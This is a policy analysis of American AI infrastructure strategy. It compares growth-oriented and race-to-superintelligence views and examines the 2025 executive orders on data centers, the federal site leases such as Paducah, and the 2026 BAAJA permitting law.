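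The commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items needed for AI. This is the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill defense orders before others.

A DX rating would get scarce equipment to the project sooner, but it would not by itself increase the supply. If the rating covered transformers, a favored data center could get one ahead of a hospital or a car factory that had ordered earlier. That trade is sensible if the country must finish one model before China does, but much less attractive if the government wants the whole economy to grow, because it would slow other builders down.

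Neither action mentions power plants or permits. A separate recommendation from the commission might even have slowed construction. It asked Congress to consider restricting or banning Chinese-controlled transformers and grid batteries that allow remote servicing or monitoring. The security concern is serious. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to protect a national project, warns that American data centers rely on Chinese-made components that an adversary could compromise for spying. But transformers are already scarce, and a ban would leave American developers with fewer suppliers.

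Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considered a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, a size that Epoch's earlier work had examined as a possibility for the end of the decade. It found that a unified national project could have reached that size by the end of 2027, for a smaller yearly share of national income than the Apollo moon program cost. Pooling the computers that companies already had would have gained about a year. A government that needs only a year's lead can therefore get much of it by taking control of existing machines, without building anything.

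Congress had some interest in the idea. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. But the commission's own priorities look different a year later. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

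### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known critique of the Manhattan Project idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They agree with the idea's supporters that the sole owner of a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and conclude that this is why no rival would let the project finish.

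"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) describes the AI program proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 as a compound in the American desert. Satellites could see it, missiles could reach it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. The paper argues that China would expect either to live under American domination or to suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI, so it would have good reason to sabotage the project before either could happen.

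Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly tamper with the training to make the model worse than expected, or openly use malicious software to attack the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. Physical strikes would come next, and a wider war would be the last step. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should try for a monopoly.

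"Superintelligence Strategy" treats a power plant beside a data center as a target. It argues that burying the data center would not help much, since construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. It proposes instead that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, because the threat of attack deters each side only if both remain vulnerable. It also recommends building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A remote site may need a long new transmission line or its own generators, which would add to the delays that Aschenbrenner wanted to remove.

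The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers of advanced chips would need a license that records each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said they were. A chip could also estimate its own location from how long signals take to reach it from known points, and shut down if someone had moved it to a forbidden country. The strategy calls for labs to be secure against terrorists and rogue employees, but treats protection against another superpower as implausible. Attempting it would drive away foreign researchers and alarm the rival.

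The third part, competitiveness, comes close to the growth view. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its models are, since the chips will do work that people now do. They want the United States to make its own drones, and to make advanced chips at home in case a conflict cuts off Taiwan, where most of them now come from.

The sabotage threat is weaker than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while the same data center can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A state might wait too long for proof, or could start a war by attacking an ordinary cloud service on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to reduce this danger, perhaps carried out by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. Sabotage would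 also become harder if developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites. Aschenbrenner considered that possible, and noted that it would make the electricity much easier to find.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

These strategies differ mainly in what they assume about the future. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, try to make such assumptions explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026; republished by Kritik Bakış). They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time at uneven abilities, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the best models or planning to imitate them and sell cheap versions. Each question has two possible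 answers, which combine to make eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Easy to copy? | Is China racing? | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, set the strictest enforceable export controls, harden data centers, work with China against loss of control |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Fund research without an emergency program, guard the lead, slow down for safety when needed |
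| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Race defensively, strengthen cyber and biological defenses, cooperate against rogue actors |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Use a brief lead to block others or to build defenses, invest in robots and advanced manufacturing |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Support industry for the long term, spread AI at home and abroad, keep export controls |
| 6 | No | No | No | Focus on safety and shared prosperity, give partners access but keep critical parts at home |
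| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Help build data centers abroad, open or license safe models, rely less on export controls |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default, let investment follow revenue |

World One matches the breakthrough view almost exactly, and it is the only world in which Sullivan and Feldman suggest a new Manhattan Project. In World Two, superintelligence is just as powerful and just as hard to copy, but they see no need for a crash program because China is not racing to build it. The case for emergency construction therefore depends on China's intentions as well as on the technology.

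Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then add protection against the worst worlds, even unlikely ones. They also advise officials to prefer measures that can be reversed. Computing power and the energy to run it do well on this test because Sullivan and Feldman expect most of the worlds to require both, along with robots, advanced manufacturing, scientific talent and allies. They do not estimate how much power each world needs, so a government using the framework would still not know whether to build 10 GW or 100 GW.

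The framework has no obvious place for Davidson's argument either. It links superintelligence with a contest to reach it first, and slower progress with a contest to spread the technology. Davidson imagines extremely capable AI whose benefits still depend on how many factories and power plants a country has. World Four comes closest, since it combines superintelligence with robots and manufacturing, but in that world China is the country expected to connect AI to the physical world.

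### What the two views prescribe

Both views call for more electricity, and quickly. On most other matters they agree in part or pull in different directions.

| Matter | Growth view | Breakthrough view | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Cheap and abundant for the whole economy, growing for decades | Gigawatts for the leading cluster as soon as possible | Yes |
| Sites | Many, wherever power is cheap, including in partner countries | A few guarded sites at home or in close allies | No |
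| Secrecy | Wide use and licensing, with limits if rivals could copy fast enough to matter | Vetted staff, protected weights, isolated laboratories | No |
| Chips | As many as possible, in many hands | Priority for the leading project, strict export controls | Partly: both need a secure supply |
| Robots | Central, because they remove the limit on labor | Useful mainly after the first model exists | Partly: both want them eventually |
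| Allies | A large trading bloc and many customers | A small circle that shares secrets and chip-making | Partly: both need chip-making allies |
| Agreements with rivals | Possible at any time, since no single date decides the outcome | Nonproliferation after one side has won, or restraint under threat of sabotage | No |

Supporters of the breakthrough view also disagree among themselves. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. He thinks any earlier treaty would collapse because each side could gain too much by secretly breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust voluntary pauses for much the same reason, but they think the threat of sabotage could hold both sides back before anyone wins. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy that can defeat Chinese spies, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider unworkable and provocative.

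### How long a lead would have to last

Critics say that AI has no threshold beyond which a lead becomes permanent. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI may be less like a bomb than like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge. Most military technologies have been built from such inputs, and a government can keep a fighter jet's design secret without controlling every company that makes metal or electronics. On this view, there may be no single difficult step that the United States could stop China from repeating.

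The Asia Society's estimate of a two- to three-month gap fits the critics' view, as do the many ways to copy a model that Sullivan and Feldman list. A rival can steal the model's weights, invent better training methods for older chips, or train a weaker system to imitate the stronger one's answers.

The reply is that a lead need not last if its holder uses it at once. Aschenbrenner thought AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months. Before the first superintelligence was in wide use, it might then disable a rival's forces by hacking them. Sullivan and Feldman also warn that even in World Three, where copying is easy, the United States would be exposed for a time if another country reached superintelligence first. In World Four, Washington could use a lead of a few months to stop others from reaching superintelligence or, more peacefully, to strengthen its own and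 its allies' defenses.

This answers the claim that easy copying makes a lead worthless, but it would require the leader's officials to recognize what they had, trust a barely tested system, and decide to attack a nuclear-armed country, all within a few months. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Defensive use is more plausible because it doesn't require a decision to attack, but it gives the leader safety rather than dominance.

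Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, enough to stop for six months if a model looked untrustworthy. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because each side would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of the other. By his reasoning, the lead that might be enough to win a war is too short to develop the technology safely. The two years he wanted is also several times longer than the lead the United States seems to have.

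If a short lead were decisive, the case for much of the construction would also be weaker. If the contest ends in 2028, only plants and data centers running by then can affect it. A government that expected this would do better to redirect existing power and chips, speed up half-finished projects and guard its laboratories.

A safety pause of the kind Aschenbrenner described would stop training, but construction of data centers and power plants could continue. On the growth view, such a pause would do a country little harm, because its total capacity would keep rising. On the breakthrough view, the country would give up part of its lead, which Aschenbrenner thought it should be willing to do if the lead was comfortable. The race might also be faster after the pause, because labs would have more computers when they resumed training.

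## Presidential orders on data-center sites and power

In 2025 two American presidents ordered federal agencies to help companies build AI data centers. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, six days before leaving office. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which also revoked Biden's order, on July 23. Executive orders can open federal land, set deadlines for officials and change how agencies apply existing laws, but they cannot provide money that Congress has not approved. Counties and states still make most decisions about zoning and power lines.

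Both presidents wanted faster permits and more power plants. Biden focused on a few sites where companies would train frontier models, while Trump offered help to almost any large AI data center and its suppliers.

### A few training sites or a national network

*Build AI in America* (2025), which the AI company Anthropic published in the same month as Trump's order, explains this contrast. It divides AI's demand for power between training and *inference*, which means using a finished model. Companies train the largest models mostly inside single data centers full of linked chips, so they need gigawatts of power in a few particular places. Inference works better in many smaller data centers near customers, because long delays in sending data spoil some uses.

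Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. The estimate started from three outside forecasts for that year.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Gigawatts in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | AI computing equipment worldwide, without cooling | About 80, of which 56 in the United States |
| RAND | AI worldwide | 117 |
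| Berkeley Lab | All American data centers, most of their power for AI | 74–132 |

U.S. data centers use almost half of the world's data-center power. Half of RAND's figure is about 58 GW, and Anthropic concluded that the country had to be ready to run at least 50 GW to keep pace.

It also estimated total power demand from the needs of single training runs. The company expected to use a 2 GW data center for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one in 2028. If four or five American companies each need 5 GW, training alone will take 20 to 25 GW. Many experts expect inference to use at least as much power as training, which brings the total to 40 to 50 GW or more.

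The 5 GW figure is plausible. It is half of what Aschenbrenner projected for the largest cluster in 2028, and at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, a company with a 1 GW site would reach 5 GW in about two years. The total is less certain because it assumes that several companies can afford to train at that scale and that the United States keeps its share of the world's data centers. Forecasts also change quickly. In 2023, a leading one put worldwide AI demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW. Anthropic would also buy some of this power, so it has an interest in faster permits.

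The 2028 date left little time. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a developer would need its permits by 2026. New transmission lines finished since 2005 had taken more than 10 years on average. Builders completed only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

For the training sites, the company proposed that developers lease land from the Defense or Energy Department. Leasing federal land avoids state and local zoning, one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail, but it requires a federal environmental review under NEPA. Federal officials can speed up that review, while they have little power over how quickly a county board acts. They could also study the typical effects of data centers before anyone picks a site. The Energy Department could use existing laws to become a partner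 in short transmission lines and approve them in place of state regulators.

Because the network for inference needs support in every region, Anthropic recommended faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants, federal corridors for transmission lines, loans to makers of grid equipment, strategic reserves of transformers and turbines, and more training for electricians. It thought the president could do all this without new powers from Congress.

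A government that held the breakthrough view would build something like the training sites, and one that held the growth view would build something like the wider network. The match is only approximate, because a company can use a training site for inference once it has finished a model.

### Biden's sites for frontier models

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), concerned "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to produce a model that roughly matched or beat the best in existence. The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three sites to lease to companies, which would own what they built there. Officials were to prefer land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity and away from wetlands and endangered species. The target was to have the data centers running at full capacity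 by the end of 2027.

The clean-power condition required a data center's owner to have bought, by the time the center opened, enough new clean electricity to match its use hour by hour, from plants able to deliver it there. Solar farms could not meet the hourly requirement at night without a great deal of storage. Gas and coal plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. A new nuclear plant was very unlikely to open by 2027, so the main options were solar, wind, batteries and geothermal.

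To find that power quickly, Biden's order directed officials to look for planned plants that already had a grid-connection agreement but had no buyer for their power and had not started construction. A data center could buy the power from such a plant, and neither would have to start at the back of the connection queue. The order also gave the Energy Department 60 days to make grid operators begin reporting their unused capacity, and 120 days to list the most promising connection points.

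The security conditions covered the models as well as the buildings. Companies had to follow federal standards for protecting their models' weights. They had to let the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, examine the models they developed or ran at the site. They also had to disclose their investors, exclude any that the government considered a security risk, and offer their models to the government for national-security work on terms at least as good as the market's.

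Other conditions had little to do with security. The companies would pay all costs, including environmental reviews, any new transmission lines and the land at market value. They would buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories, or plan to, and would offer spare computing power to startups. The departments would judge bidders partly on wages and apprenticeships. If a group of small or medium-sized organizations made a good enough proposal, it was supposed to win at least one of the sites.

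In form, this order is the closest any president has come to what the breakthrough view recommends, with a few guarded sites, a deadline less than three years away and a government claim on the results. It was still far from a Manhattan Project, because competing private companies would have owned the data centers and the models. Developers also had to meet the hourly power test, the labor standards and the chip rules, any of which could make them miss the 2027 deadline.

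Biden's stated reasons were mixed too. One was to "prevent adversaries from gaining access to, and using, powerful future systems". The order's Federal Register text also describes rivals as racing to lead in both the "development and adoption" of AI, and adoption is the focus of the growth view. Biden added in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) that the work would help America "lead the world in clean energy deployment". He did not claim in the order's statement of purpose that one model would settle the contest.

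### Trump's help for anything large

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training or inference, whether or not it is used for frontier AI. It also covers what data centers depend on, such as power plants, pipelines, transformers and chips, and the factories that make them.

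A project of either kind qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order's $500 million threshold matters mainly for suppliers, because every data center that fits the order's definition needs more than 100 megawatts and therefore qualifies regardless of cost. A $600 million transformer factory that uses 20 megawatts would meet the threshold, and a cheaper factory could qualify if a secretary designated it.

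The main relief from environmental review is the *categorical exclusion*, a finding that a class of actions normally does no significant harm and so needs no detailed study. Trump gave agencies 10 days to list their existing exclusions and told the White House's environmental council to coordinate new ones for data centers and their suppliers.

Under the order, officials also presume that federal funding alone does not require a NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. A $400 million federal loan toward a $1 billion gas plant would qualify for this presumption, but a $600 million loan would not. The plant with the smaller loan might still need a review for another reason, such as a lease of federal land.

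Other clauses direct the Environmental Protection Agency to ease rules on air, water and toxic substances, and to find polluted former industrial land that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials are to do a single study of the common effects of data-center construction, covering the next 10 years, which should shorten the review of each project. The Army is to consider a single nationwide permit for building in wetlands and waterways. Large projects can also use FAST-41, a process created by a 2015 law, in which agencies publish and coordinate their review schedules.

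These measures help only where a federal agency has a decision to make. A data center on private land that needs no federal permit or money never required a NEPA review, so an exclusion makes no difference to it. It still needs county approval and a connection to the grid. Trump's order contains no measure on grid connections, and by revoking Biden's order he also ended the search for spare capacity that it included. FERC, an independent agency, separately took up the rules for connecting large users.

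| Matter | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Those able to train frontier models, on federal land | Any that need over 100 megawatts for AI, on federal or private land |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other plants that can run on demand |
| Environmental review | An advance study of typical effects, then faster reviews of each site | Exclusions from detailed review, and looser rules for projects with federal money |
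| Grid connection | A search for spare capacity and underused connection points | No measure |
| Security | Protected weights, government testing of models, limits on investors | No conditions on models or weights |
| Cost | Companies pay in full | Federal loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
| Target for full operation | End of 2027 | None |

Biden excluded ordinary gas plants, the usual choice for a company that wants steady power. Trump's list does not mention solar or wind, though an official might read its wording to include a solar farm that serves a data center. Anthropic wanted developers to be free to choose any source, and thought that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the cheapest options for training sites until advanced nuclear plants were ready. Anthropic's approach is the better policy on both views of AI, because a government short of electricity has little reason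 to reject any source of it.

### The Action Plan's reasons for building

The White House published a broader strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on the day Trump signed the order. Its introduction predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It expects AI to bring "an industrial revolution" through new materials, chemicals, drugs and sources of energy. The infrastructure chapter compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which also needed new factories and power. An online summary of the plan adds that growth ultimately comes from the uses of a technology.

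Trump's order has the same emphasis as these growth-view arguments. In it, he promised "bold, large-scale industrial plans" to extend the country's lead in manufacturing.

The White House mostly wanted to be first in size, although the plan's language suggests a race with a finish line. The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the country must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its introduction compares the contest to the space race, which most Americans remember for a single landing on the moon. But neither the introduction nor the infrastructure chapter mentions AGI or superintelligence, or identifies a model that would end the race.

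Two proposals fit the breakthrough view. One is for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The other is for agreements that would give the Pentagon first claim on commercial computing in a national emergency. These agreements would reduce the delay that Pruet and colleagues call Compute Mobilization Latency, and they would cost very little because commercial revenue would cover the cost of the machines until an emergency.

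The plan's program for the grid has three stages. First, utilities would keep old power plants open and draw on backup generators when demand peaks. Next, they would get more from the existing network by upgrading lines and having large customers cut their use at critical times. Finally, they would add new plants that can run on demand, including geothermal, nuclear fission and eventually fusion. Keeping an old plant open is about the fastest way to get more electricity, so it would suit someone who expects the race to end in 2028, while fusion makes sense only for a government planning much further ahead.

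In a speech that day, Trump promised that the country would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. Anthropic put China's additions in 2024 at more than 400 GW and the American total at about a tenth of that. Matching China would therefore have required roughly a tenfold increase with five months of the year left, which no permitting order could have achieved.

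### From 16 sites to a few leases

The federal land program survived the change of president better than the rest of Biden's order. In April 2025, with Biden's order still in force, Trump's Energy Department named 16 of its properties as possible sites. It later chose four to offer to companies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The law firm Pillsbury thought the department's moves and the July order could make federal land a "strategic backbone for national AI infrastructure".

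The most detailed public plan is for Paducah, Kentucky, which ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) described as a Cold War uranium enrichment site. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8 GW data-center campus there, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra Energy, a power company, would build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the site. Private investors would pay the full cost of more than $100 billion.

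Even this project is well behind the schedule that Biden set for his sites.

| Step | Biden's target | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the site | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Invite proposals | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Announce the developer | June 2025 | July 2026 |
| Finish the project | December 2027 | 2031 (expected) |

A gas turbine ordered in the summer of 2026 would also arrive in 2031, given the typical five-year wait. The US Department of Energy does not cite this wait as the reason for the date, but Biden's ban on ordinary gas plants would at least have spared his sites the delay. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the agreement under which a local cooperative would supply the campus with power.

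The department promises that the project will produce more electricity than it uses and so help to lower bills in the region. But if the campus ran at its full 1.8 GW, the gas plants would have only 0.2 GW to spare, and that surplus would disappear whenever a large unit shut down for repairs. The batteries would help when demand is high, but they only store electricity and don't generate it.

Savannah River is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of generation, from natural gas at first and advanced reactors later. Because the site would generate twice the power its data center needs, it could supply much more to the grid than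 Paducah could. World Nuclear News also links the project to Trump's 2025 orders on advanced reactors and on energy production.

The Department of Energy asked for proposals in October 2025 for data centers on two tracts totaling 245 acres at Oak Ridge, but by August 2026 it was turning down the companies that responded, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio, but had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

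The spokesman gave no other reason. The two counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year bans on new data centers, though not within the city. Building on federal land is supposed to protect developers from this kind of local opposition, so if the opposition influenced the decision, that would be a bad sign for the program.

Portsmouth was not among the four sites the department first chose, but by late summer 2026 it was one of the two furthest along. In late August, none of the sites had a new AI data center ready to operate. Officials were still working on the leases at the two leading sites, more than a year after Trump's order and within 16 months of Biden's target date for data centers to run at full capacity.

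Paducah and Savannah River would together provide 2.8 GW of computing, less than 6% of the 50 GW that Anthropic expected the country to need by 2028. Paducah will also miss the 2028 date by about three years. This is a poor result for anyone who expects a decisive model before 2030. It is tolerable on the growth view, because a gas plant that opens in 2031 can run for decades. Companies build most American data centers on private land, outside this program.

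A project that opens in 2031 will also need the support of the president who takes office in 2029. Trump revoked Biden's order six months after it was issued, and a successor could revoke Trump's as easily. An act of Congress is harder to undo, which is one advantage of changing the permitting rules through legislation such as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA).

### The Genesis Mission and "Manhattan Project 2.0"

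Energy Department officials have compared work at these sites to the Manhattan Project, the comparison that proponents of the breakthrough view favor. While Oak Ridge was still a candidate, an acting assistant secretary said it would play a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Pounds. One of the two tracts at Oak Ridge includes part of K-25, the plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs.

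In November 2025, Trump issued an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, research data and automated laboratories in one platform, and to train AI models there for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

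The government runs the Genesis Mission through its own laboratories, as it did the Manhattan Project. But the Manhattan Project had a single product, while Genesis is supposed to yield many discoveries that companies can turn into power plants, medicines and chips. That purpose fits the growth view, although some of the research could also lead to weapons.

The land leases resemble the Manhattan Project even less, because officials in the 1940s decided what their plants would make and who could enter them. When the US Department of Energy announced the Paducah campus, it cited 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that such projects would "ensure the United States wins the AI race". The announcement does not name an AI company that will use the campus or commit anyone to train a frontier model there. Biden's order would have required bidders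 to submit a plan for training one.

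## The American permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, shortened the deadline for opponents to sue and gave regulators new power over transmission lines. Only Congress could make these changes, though an executive order can speed up federal agencies, as Trump's 2025 order on data centers did.

The law covers far more than AI. The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a favorable guide from a Washington think tank, sorts the bill into 12 topics, including transmission, geothermal energy, hydropower, mining and historic preservation. Only one is about data centers, but many of the others will affect data centers because they help determine how soon a new power plant, pipeline or transmission line can open.

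### Environmental reviews and lawsuits

Opponents can sue a federal agency if they think its NEPA review left something out. BAAJA shortens some reviews and makes these lawsuits much less powerful. The table is based on *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), from the energy news site Joule Post.

| Rule | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue over a NEPA review | Up to 6 years | 150 days |
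| What a court can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval or halt construction | Send the review back for correction while the project continues |
| Who can sue | Anyone who claims harm from the decision | Only people who claim direct harm and raised the issue during public comment |
| Term of nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act | 5 years | 10 years |
| State refusal to certify a project under water-quality rules | Possible on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |
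| Consultation on endangered species | On its own timetable | Shorter, and tied to the NEPA deadlines |

The 150-day limit applies to any suit filed since the law was signed. The public-comment rule applies only to projects whose comment period falls after that date. Judges can't freeze a project at the start of a case merely because the agency may have violated NEPA.

The SPEED Act, a 2025 House bill, had the same 150-day limit. Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects* also gives six years as the old limit for energy projects. The pipefitters' union UA (2026) had asked Congress for 180 days, so the law is stricter than some of its natural supporters wanted.

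The change to court remedies probably matters more than the deadline for suing. Few opponents would have gained by waiting six years, since they already had good reason to sue before construction was far along. But a bank might hesitate to finance a gas plant if a judge could still cancel its approval. Under BAAJA, a successful NEPA suit leaves the approval in place, which reduces the risk to lenders and gives opponents less reason to sue.

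Joule Post cites two studies of how much lawsuits delay projects. In one, the research group Resources for the Future found that opponents filed lawsuits against half of the wind projects and nearly a third of the solar projects that completed the most detailed kind of NEPA review. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, and the others took 38. The lawsuits may not have caused the whole 15-month difference, since opponents are more likely to sue over large, disputed projects that would have been slow anyway.

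The Breakthrough Institute reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Many disputes end before they reach an appeals court, so the typical lawsuit probably causes a shorter delay.

The law also changes how agencies decide which projects need a detailed review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced let an agency combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover a single project. An agency could also skip its own study if a state or tribal review had served the same purpose. Other agencies had to accept the lead agency's decision about how much review a project needed. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures.

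Two new exclusions could have an effect sooner than the rest. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) describes one for upgrading existing gas pipelines and one for "reconductoring", or putting new wires on an existing transmission line. Better wires can carry more power on the same towers, so a utility can add capacity without finding a new route.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also pay to rebuild the agencies' permitting staff. An agency short of biologists and engineers might miss its deadlines or write worse reviews, and under the new rules a flawed review is less likely to stop a project.

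### Permits that are harder to cancel

The Democrats who negotiated the law wanted it to protect permits as well as speed them up. In February 2026, the Institute for Progress's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* reported that Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich had paused the talks because the Trump administration was blocking offshore wind projects. They had little reason to vote for faster permits if the president could keep canceling the projects they cared about.

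BAAJA therefore limits the government's ability to withdraw approval from a project that has its final permit. This should protect a wind farm approved in 2027 from cancellation during the rest of Trump's term. A gas plant approved that year should also be safer under the president who takes office in 2029, which is one reason some Democrats disliked the bill. Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, reported opponents' fear that the bill would lock in the administration's decisions on federal land.

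For companies building AI infrastructure, this protection may matter as much as the faster reviews. The Paducah campus, for example, will probably still be under construction when the next president takes office, but any final federal permits it has by then will be harder to revoke than Trump's order.

### One power line under the old and new rules

Suppose a company wants to build a 400-mile transmission line from wind farms in one state to data centers in another. The line must cross several rivers, a national forest, and a third state whose residents would see the towers but get none of the power.

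Under the old rules, the company needed approval from regulators in all three states, because federal law leaves most decisions about routes to the states. The state in the middle had an obvious reason to refuse. If that state refused or took more than a year to decide, the company could sometimes ask the federal energy regulator, FERC, to approve the line under its "backstop" authority.

That authority was too narrow to help most developers. Congress created it in 2005 for areas the energy secretary had designated as National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors, but court rulings in 2009 and 2011 largely disabled it. Regulators never used it in that form, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). In 2021 Congress tried to fix it by clarifying that FERC could step in when a state had declined to permit a line (Congressional Research Service, *Federalism and the Electricity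 Markets*, 2025), but the line still had to be inside a designated corridor.

The company also needed permission from the Forest Service to cross the forest, which required a NEPA review. It had to consult wildlife officials if the route threatened a protected species, and it might need water permits for work in the rivers. Even after it completed these steps, an opponent could sue over the NEPA review and ask a judge to cancel the permission.

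Under BAAJA, the process should begin with better planning. The law firm Orrick's summary, *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026), explains that regional grid operators must plan new lines and study new power plants together at least every two years, and must also plan across regional borders. A line from distant wind farms to data centers is easier to justify when planners consider both ends.

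The company still applies to the three states, but if the middle one refuses, the company may now be able to go to FERC even if the line is outside any corridor. It still needs a NEPA review and permission to cross the forest, but the wildlife consultation follows the same schedule. If the line is one of the gas and transmission projects the law specifies, a state has nine months to decide on its water-quality certification. Opponents then have 150 days to sue, and if they win, the company can keep building while the agency corrects its review.

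The time this saves depends on which step would have delayed the line. A line that every state wanted benefits mainly from the limits on lawsuits, but one that a single state opposed might never have been built under the old rules. Even if approvals took only three years, a line proposed in 2027 would probably not carry power before 2034, because construction alone takes at least four years. This part of the law therefore suits the growth view much better than the breakthrough view. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, found that even environmental groups fighting the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals.

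### Who pays for a data center's power

A data center pays for the electricity it uses, like any other customer. The political argument is about who pays for the substation that connects it, the regional power lines needed to serve it, and any new power plants.

Other customers can end up paying for the grid upgrades a data center requires. Suppose a region's transmission lines cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 9 GW at peak. A new data center adds 1 GW and requires upgrades that cost another $200 million a year. If everyone shares the $1.2 billion in proportion to peak use, the data center pays $120 million and the other customers pay $1.08 billion, $80 million more than before. If the data center instead pays for all of the upgrades plus a tenth of the original cost, it pays $300 million and the other customers pay $100 million less than before.

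BAAJA moves the country toward the second method. It requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). The analysts, from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, forecast that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the law, $35 billion more than they might otherwise. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work.

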